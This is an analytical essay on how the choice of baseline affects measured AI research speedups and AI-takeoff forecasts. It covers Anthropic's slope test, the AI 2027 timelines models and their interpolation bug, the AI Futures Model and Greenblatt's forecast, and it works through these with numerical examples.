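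This result is only weak evidence about how much Mythos Preview sped up research. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and its staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks by then. Most of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before they had access. Anthropic may also have built the two models at different scales, in which case a gap between them doesn't show that progress had slowed.

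The return to trend fits a one-time gain from, say, an unusually large training run or a single good idea. To see how the slope test would treat such a gain, suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, gains an extra six points from one model, and then continues rising by 15 points a year.

| Time since the breakpoint | Total gain | Average slope | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 points | 51 a year | 3.4x |
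| 1 year | 21 points | 21 a year | 1.4x |
| 2 years | 36 points | 18 a year | 1.2x |

A permanent doubling would keep the ratio at 2x, so the two explanations become easier to tell apart with time. But Anthropic leaves out models that don't set a new record, which delays the answer. In the example, models on the old trend would take almost five months to catch up with the exceptional one, and the test would exclude any released before then. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the calculation for this reason. The same rule would exclude Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said in May did not advance beyond its most capable model.

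Anthropic again concluded that the later Claude Opus 5 had not crossed either part of the threshold. It judged that the model was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and still not close to replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers. Opus 5 was also less suited to showing a new acceleration, because it was no more capable overall than the already released Claude Fable 5.

METR tentatively estimates that, as of October 2026, AI use accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic's own account in April was quite different. Both could be right, because Anthropic was discussing the advances behind one model and METR was assessing the company half a year later.

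The 80% is a share of the acceleration, so calculating the speedup also requires the size of that acceleration. If progress rose from 1 to 1.5 units a year, AI caused 0.4 of the extra 0.5. The pace without AI would have been 1.1, so the speedup is 1.5/1.1, or 1.36x. If progress rose from 1 to 2 units, the same 80% gives a speedup of 1.67x.

### What the trend already contains

The expected pace can already include help from AI, and the better a forecast captures that help, the less of it appears when actual progress is compared with the forecast. Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 points every year without AI, but with AI it gains 11 points in 2024, 12.5 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The speedup over no AI in 2026 is 1.5x. A forecaster who expects the average of the two previous years predicts 11.75 points for 2026, so actual progress is 1.28x the forecast. One who expects the percentage growth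 from 2024 to 2025 to repeat predicts 14.2 points, so actual progress is only 1.06x the forecast.

Starting the trend earlier avoids most of this problem but brings in other changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: Epoch's own index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models.

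Companies could have invented reasoning models without any help from AI, so faster progress after their arrival doesn't show that AI sped up research. The gain would still count as acceleration if the baseline were the pace of 2018–2024, but it would be part of the normal pace if the baseline were a trend that began with reasoning models. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition would also exclude much of the gain, because it allows the comparison company to use existing models to write and grade training material.

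Using a trend as the baseline also means assuming that compute will keep growing as it did before. Based on the figures in Anthropic's 2025 policy, training compute accounts for about 40% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If its growth slowed from 4.2x to 2x a year and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow about 17x a year instead of 35x, which is 21% slower on that scale. To keep the total at 35x, algorithms and post-training would have to improve 1.35 times as fast. If AI made that possible, overall progress would look unchanged even though AI had sped up software research by 35%.

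### When ideas get harder to find

Even with steady growth in compute, progress without AI may slow because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. A simple model shows how this hides a speedup:

Pace of progress = research effort / 1.25^(progress so far)

One unit of progress is the progress made in a year at the starting pace, and each unit makes the next one 25% harder. Research effort combines staff and compute, and grows by 10% a year without AI. AI adds just enough effort to keep the pace at one unit a year.

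| Year | Effort needed for a steady pace | Effort without AI | Speedup if AI disappeared now | Speedup if AI had never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1x | 1x |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.14x | 1.12x |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 1.29x | 1.23x |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.47x | 1.33x |

A slope test would give 1x every year, but by the third year, research would run at only 68% of its actual pace if the laboratory lost AI. A laboratory that had never had AI would run at 75% of the actual pace, because it would have made fewer discoveries and still have some of the easier ones left. The same distinction arose with people who lose practice in working unaided, but here the cause is the state of the field rather than the researchers' skills. After about five and a half years, progress with AI would be twice as fast as it would be if the laboratory lost AI, and the trend would still be flat.

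If progress would have slowed without AI, AI can account for more than 100% of the visible increase in pace. Suppose progress rises from 1 to 1.5 units a year, but would have fallen to 0.8 without AI. AI then adds 0.7 units a year, which is 140% of the visible increase of 0.5. The speedup is 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.88x, but someone who assumes that AI can't have caused more than the whole increase would put it at 1.5x at most.

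How much this matters depends on how quickly staff and compute grow. If research effort without AI grew by 25% a year in the example, it would keep up with the rising difficulty, and a flat trend would not hide any speedup from AI. AI companies have recently grown much faster than that, so progress without AI may not have slowed. Anthropic's index rose steadily in the years before Mythos Preview while the company expanded rapidly. This could mean that progress needed ever more effort, that extra staff and compute add little, or that points at the top of the index are harder to gain.

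### What a steady trend can rule out

When Anthropic introduced the slope test, it argued that the test was useful even though it couldn't identify causes. If the test detects no acceleration, it wrote, "we can be reasonably sure that no AI-driven acceleration is present either". This argument works only if progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. In the model above, the test detects no acceleration even though AI makes research 1.47 times as fast.

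Just before making this argument, Anthropic used diminishing returns to explain why doubling the number of researchers would not double the pace of progress. But if returns to research effort fall over time, the pace without AI can fall too, and AI can then speed up research without any visible acceleration.

The test may also miss a moderate speedup that does raise the pace of progress. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, a 1.3x speedup adds about four points a year. At that rate, it would take around 17 months for new models to be 5.8 points ahead of the old trend. Mythos Preview was that far ahead, and even its score had large error bars. A new model's help with research also takes time to show up in its successors. An unchanged trend over a few months is therefore poor evidence against a speedup of this size, although a lasting doubling of the pace should become visible fairly soon unless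 something else slows progress.

In April, the slope test and the threshold also used different baselines. The test compared progress with Anthropic's past, while the policy version that had taken effect five days earlier compared it with the pace expected without AI. A company could have passed the test and still crossed the threshold, as in the middle row of the table of invented cases. The July revision removed this mismatch by also requiring progress to be fast by historical standards. A steady trend now rules out crossing the threshold through acceleration, because the threshold no longer covers every large effect of AI.

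The new rule is reasonable for detecting a feedback loop that has already begun to speed up progress. But a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the rule's threshold, unless the AI could also replace the entire research staff. A steady trend of that kind could also end quickly. In the example, AI's contribution has to grow by about 14% a year to offset the rising difficulty. If that contribution started to grow by 30% a year, the pace of progress would rise by about 14% in the first year, with no warning in the earlier trend.

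## What the baseline does to forecasts

A forecaster can turn a speedup multiplier into a date by division. If people working without AI would need four years to reach some milestone, and AI makes research five times as fast, the milestone is 4 / 5 = 0.8 years away. Both numbers need the same baseline. The four-year estimate is based on the pace of people without AI, so the 5x must be measured against that pace too. A multiplier measured against last year's tools or the recent trend would give the wrong date.

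### From human years to calendar years

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the AI 2027 takeoff forecast on this division. They start with the superhuman coder, which does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at it than any person. The last milestone, artificial superintelligence, is vastly better than any person at every cognitive task.

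| Milestone reached | Multiplier over people alone | Years people alone would need for the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | | |

The three steps add up to 118 years of unaided work, or about nine months with AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole sequence is about a year, because the median of a total generally differs from the sum of the medians of its steps.

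The multiplier also rises during each step, because AI keeps improving between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate it exponentially, so it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the gap that researchers cross. Between the first two milestones, it starts at 5x, reaches 11.2x halfway and ends at 25x. The time for a step is then

calendar years = human-only years × (1/m_start − 1/m_end) / ln(m_end / m_start)

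The formula gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 0.4 years for the first step, compared with 0.8 years at a constant 5x and 0.16 years at a constant 25x. The published figure is closer to 0.3 because the forecast includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step would take no time. For the other two steps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, as in the table.

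About 69% of the time in the first step is spent on the first half of the gap, when AI helps least, so the lower multiplier affects the length of the step more than the higher one. Halving the superhuman coder's multiplier to 2.5x would make the first step take 0.63 years, while halving the superhuman researcher's multiplier would make it take 0.52 years.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100x faster, but that researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They estimate a 5x speedup for research overall, based on what a company could do with almost unlimited coding. It could give one project all the compute for a while (1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), waste less compute (1.2x to 2x) and test more per experiment (1.1x to 1.5x). They also allow for identical AI copies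 sharing the same blind spots, which could reduce the speedup by up to a fifth. Multiplying these estimates gives about 5.8x, which they lower to 5x.

They tried three methods for the superhuman researcher. The first, listing and multiplying the separate gains as before, gave 417x, which they thought was too high. The second started from informal surveys on how much less compute would slow research. It then adjusted for the number, quality and similarity of the AI researchers, and gave 26x.

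The third used the Forethought interviews, in which researchers imagined 30 fast AI copies of every employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland took a typical answer of 5x, doubled it to convert overall progress into software progress, and multiplied by 2.5 because every AI researcher would be as good as the company's best. The result was about 24x.

The interview question, however, used the current pace as its baseline, and in March 2024 that pace already included some help from AI. If that help made research 1.1x as fast, then 24x over the current pace is about 26x over no AI. This correction is negligible next to the difference between 24x and 417x. But if the same question were asked when AI made research 1.5x as fast, an answer of 24x would correspond to 36x over no AI.

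The two highest multipliers depend on a survey of eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The respondents thought research would go about 3.25x faster if everyone chose experiments as well as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. A superintelligent researcher exceeds the best person by two such gaps, and 3.25 × 3.25 is roughly 10, so the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x. Kokotajlo and Lifland then guessed a further factor of 8 for superintelligence.

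The simulation uses a fixed value for each of these multipliers, so the published date ranges omit a major source of uncertainty. If the superhuman researcher gave a 417x speedup and its successor ten times that, the 19-year step would take about a week. It would take about a year and a half if the speedups were 5x, the low end of the third method's range, and 50x.

### The rule for changing baselines

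A forecaster who starts from the recent trend instead of a human-only estimate needs a different multiplier, because the trend already includes AI's present help. Call the pace without AI 1. If AI now makes research m_now times as fast, and will later make it m_future times as fast, the pace will rise from m_now to m_future:

future pace relative to today = m_future / m_now

If AI speeds up research 1.3x now and 5x later, both relative to research without AI, then research will later go 5 / 1.3 = 3.85 times as fast as it does today. A milestone that is four years away at today's pace would take people without AI 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years.

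| Calculation | Years to the milestone | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 human-only years / 5 | 1.04 | None |
| 4 years at today's pace / 3.85 | 1.04 | None |
| 4 years at today's pace / 5 | 0.80 | Counts today's help twice |
| 5.2 human-only years / 3.85 | 1.35 | Leaves out today's help |

Double counting makes the remaining time too short by a factor of m_now. The error was small when AI sped up research by only a few percent. But if AI already doubles the pace, a future 5x multiplier is only 2.5 times today's pace, so dividing the time implied by the current trend by 5 gives half the correct answer.

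The opposite mistake is to read a rolling multiplier as AI's whole effect. If this year's tools make a laboratory 1.25x as fast as last year's did, and last year's made it 1.6x as fast as it would be without AI, the speedup over no AI is 2x. A project that would take five years without AI takes 2.5 years with this year's tools, but a forecaster who divides by 1.25 expects it to take four.

This mistake also exaggerates the acceleration still to come. If AI now gives 2x over no AI and will eventually give 5x, the laboratory can still speed up by 5 / 2 = 2.5x. Someone who thinks that AI now gives only 1.25x will expect a further 5 / 1.25 = 4x.

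The rule works only if both multipliers measure the same quantity. If algorithms account for half of AI progress and AI doesn't affect the other half, an AI R&D speedup of 1.3x makes overall progress 1.15 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a speedup of 5x makes it 3 times as fast. At 5x, overall progress is therefore 3 / 1.15 = 2.6 times as fast as today, and the milestone is 1.5 years away instead of 1.04. The rule also assumes that the pace without AI stays the same. If that pace fell to 0.8 of its present level because research got harder, the 3.85x speedup over today would fall to 3.1x.

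### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines

In a separate forecast for the AI 2027 project, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated how many months of work remained before the superhuman coder at the 2024 pace, then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research. Jurkovic guessed that the AI tools of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them, and Lifland roughly agreed. For the speedup with the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median was 5.5x and Lifland's was 8.5x.

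The 2024 pace already included some help from AI, so the rule above applies. If 8.5x is a speedup over no AI and 2024 tools gave 1.1x, the right multiplier for work counted at the 2024 pace is 7.7x. If the comparison case allows 2024 tools, 8.5x is correct. The project's definitions were inconsistent on this point, but the difference is small compared with Lifland's 80% range of 2.5x to 40x.

How the multiplier rises from its present level to 8.5x matters more. In a 2025 critique, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym ran the model's formula backwards and found that a multiplier of about 1.1x in 2025 implied one of about 0.6x in 2022. Taken literally, this means AI was slowing research down in 2022. The formula also made progress speed up far more between 2022 and 2025 than Jurkovic's own range of 3% to 30% allowed. The critic calculated that the multiplier for a superhuman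 coder would have to be about 1.17x to fit both 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, wrote that they had not looked closely at this part of the critique and that it mostly concerned a version of the model he had already updated. The speedups still seemed reasonable to them. They accepted several other criticisms, including that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model's typical results, and paid the critic $500. But they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They also defended modeling important factors for which they had little data, whereas the critic thought the extra parameters made the forecast look better supported than it was.

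In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction that is directly relevant to the critic's point. They had meant to interpolate only AI's added speed (the multiplier minus 1), but a bug made the code interpolate the whole multiplier. The table applies both methods to their example, in which the multiplier rises from 1.1x to 8.5x, and extends them backwards.

| Share of the gap crossed | Whole multiplier (the bug) | Only the part above 1x (as intended) |
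|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0.40x | 1.01x |
| 0% (present) | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 25% | 1.83x | 1.29x |
| 50% | 3.06x | 1.87x |
| 75% | 5.10x | 3.55x |
| 100% (superhuman coder) | 8.50x | 8.50x |

The intended method can never produce a multiplier below 1x, so it removes the strange result the critic found for 2022, which was in effect a symptom of the bug. The critic's alternative of 1.17x for a superhuman coder follows only if the buggy formula is right, so it is not a good reason to expect such a small speedup.

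The bug made AI's help arrive too early. If 60 months of work remained at the 2024 pace, and algorithms accounted for half of progress, the coder would arrive after 31 months with the bug and 39 months without it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug shifted their median by about nine months. Both versions use the same baseline and the same multipliers at each end, so a forecaster also needs to know how the multiplier changes in between.

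Readers who ran the original code without any speedups got later dates. One found that Lifland's median moved from about the end of 2028 to March 2031, while the critic found a delay of about four years. The assumed multipliers therefore made the forecast at least two years earlier, and the only estimate of their present level was a guess of 3% to 30%.

### Uplift in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model in December 2025 and renamed the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift". With Lifland's median settings, the simpler of the two old timelines models had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The new model predicted December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference from January 2027 came from smaller speedups before the superhuman coder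 and better treatment of diminishing returns.

Correcting the bug explains only about half of the reduction in those early speedups. The rest comes from replacing the interpolation with a new model, in which uplift depends on how much coding AI can automate, how good it is at choosing experiments, and how much experiment compute the company has. The forecasters now set these inputs and calculate the uplift from them, instead of picking a value for the day when AI automates all coding.

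The no-AI baseline is now part of the milestone's definition. An "automated coder" is an AI system that would let a present-day company with no human coders do research as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. If the comparison were with coders who had the latest tools, the milestone would get harder to reach every time the tools improved.

In the same update, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than METR's measure of task length, if anyone had good data. With a careful study every six months, for example, he could estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeats the point in the discussion below it, calling a solid uplift trend significantly better evidence than the task-length trend.

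By August 2026, the group was using uplift in this way despite the weak data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, uses estimates of uplift and revenue to work out how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially, as in the corrected interpolation. In the full model, its doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation of coding.

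Subtracting 1 from the multiplier makes the choice of baseline more important. In a simple invented example, AI now gives a 2x speedup over no AI, full automation of coding arrives at 5x, and uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 4, which takes two doublings, or 12 months. A forecaster who mistakenly enters a rolling figure of 1.25x starts from 0.25 and needs four doublings, or 24 months.

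Changing the baseline alters the forecast even when the change is applied consistently. If 2024 tools gave a 1.25x speedup over no AI, then today's 2x becomes 1.6x relative to those tools, and the 5x target becomes 4x. Uplift minus 1 now has to grow from 0.6 to 3, which takes 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the same doubling time. Ratios of multipliers stay the same when the baseline changes, but subtracting 1 measures AI's whole contribution only when 1x means no AI.

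AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. It announced in the title of its November 2026 update that the "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, now looked likely in 2027 after all.

### A high multiplier and a rising one

A high multiplier doesn't by itself mean that progress will accelerate. Two forecasters might agree that a capability index now rises by 15 points a year, but one thinks AI makes progress 1.2x as fast as it would be without AI, and the other thinks 2x. Without AI, the first would expect 12.5 points a year and the second 7.5. But if both expect the multiplier to stay constant, and nothing else changes, they both predict 15 points every year from now on.

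To predict acceleration, the forecasters would have to expect the multiplier to rise. A target 60 points away would take four years at the present pace. If the multiplier grew by 30% a year, it would take about 2.7 years, whether the multiplier started at 1.2x or at 2x. The starting level matters only when the forecasters predict a specific future multiplier. If both expect 5x by some date, the one who starts at 1.2x predicts a pace 4.2 times today's, and the one who starts at 2x predicts a pace 2.5 times today's.

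Even the steady pace holds only if ideas don't get harder to find, and the original AI 2027 timelines model didn't account for that difficulty. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model so that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same amount of progress. That change alone moved his median 13 months later in one version of the forecast and eight months in the other.

Suppose a laboratory has done ten years of research and keeps its human effort constant, but from now on AI permanently doubles its research effort.

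| Years from now | Progress without AI, in doublings of total effort | Progress with a constant 2x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 2.81 | 1.40 |

AI doubles the laboratory's progress only at the beginning. The ratio then falls, and the laboratory with AI never gets more than one doubling ahead. If human effort were instead growing fast enough to double total effort every 18 months, a constant 2x multiplier would eventually put the laboratory 18 months ahead of where it would have been, and from then on it would progress no faster than without AI. The constant multiplier can bring a milestone forward by up to 18 months, but lasting acceleration requires the multiplier to keep rising.

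The AI Futures forecasts for the period after full automation depend heavily on how long each doubling of the multiplier takes. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, four doublings would take about 15 months, and in principle an unlimited number would fit into 20 months. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if better choice of experiments is the only source of improvement. Four doublings would then take about 32 months, again starting with one of six months.

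AI Futures Project is very unsure which is right. On the same assumption, doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and 17% are at least as extreme as the old model. Growing compute and better coding would also speed up progress in practice. Measuring today's multiplier can't settle which is right, because even an exact value for one date doesn't show how fast the multiplier is growing.

### What 4x would do to Greenblatt's forecast

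In Redwood Research's essay about Mythos Preview, Greenblatt gives a median forecast of four years until an automated coder and five years until "AI R&D parity", a later milestone. He says these medians would drop to about 1.3 and 2.5 years if he came to believe that Anthropic really had 4x serial labor acceleration.

Faster progress alone can't explain such large changes. By his own conversion, a 4x speedup would make overall progress 1.75x as fast as without AI, while his estimate of 1.55x makes it about 1.18x as fast. With a 4x speedup, progress would be 1.75 / 1.18 = 1.48 times as fast as he now thinks.

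| Milestone | Greenblatt's forecast | Divided by 1.48 | His forecast if the 4x were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 4 years | 2.7 years | About 1.3 years |
| AI R&D parity | 5 years | 3.4 years | About 2.5 years |

Even the middle column probably exaggerates the effect of speed. Greenblatt must already expect AI to speed up research more as it approaches these milestones, so his forecasts of four and five years already include part of the 1.48x. He explains in a footnote that the change comes almost entirely from inferring that if AI can do the work of 4x serial acceleration, it must be much closer to automating research than he had thought. He would also conclude that AI gives more acceleration at a given level of capability, but this would affect his dates less.

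This inference needs a no-AI baseline. A 4x speedup over people working without AI is evidence of what AI can do, but a 4x speedup over last year's tools also depends on how weak those tools were. The inference also requires the 4x to be serial labor acceleration, not a speedup on tasks that staff would otherwise have skipped.

Greenblatt's reasoning seems to conflict with the rule for changing baselines, under which a higher multiplier today leaves less acceleration to come, because the rule holds the remaining work fixed, for example at four years at today's pace. Greenblatt treats a high multiplier as evidence that less work remains. How much a forecaster should adjust therefore depends on how reliably uplift indicates that AI is close to automating research. Greenblatt considers uplift among the most relevant things to track for this, and he expects that some people at Anthropic would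 lengthen their forecasts if the true figure turned out to be much lower than they believe.
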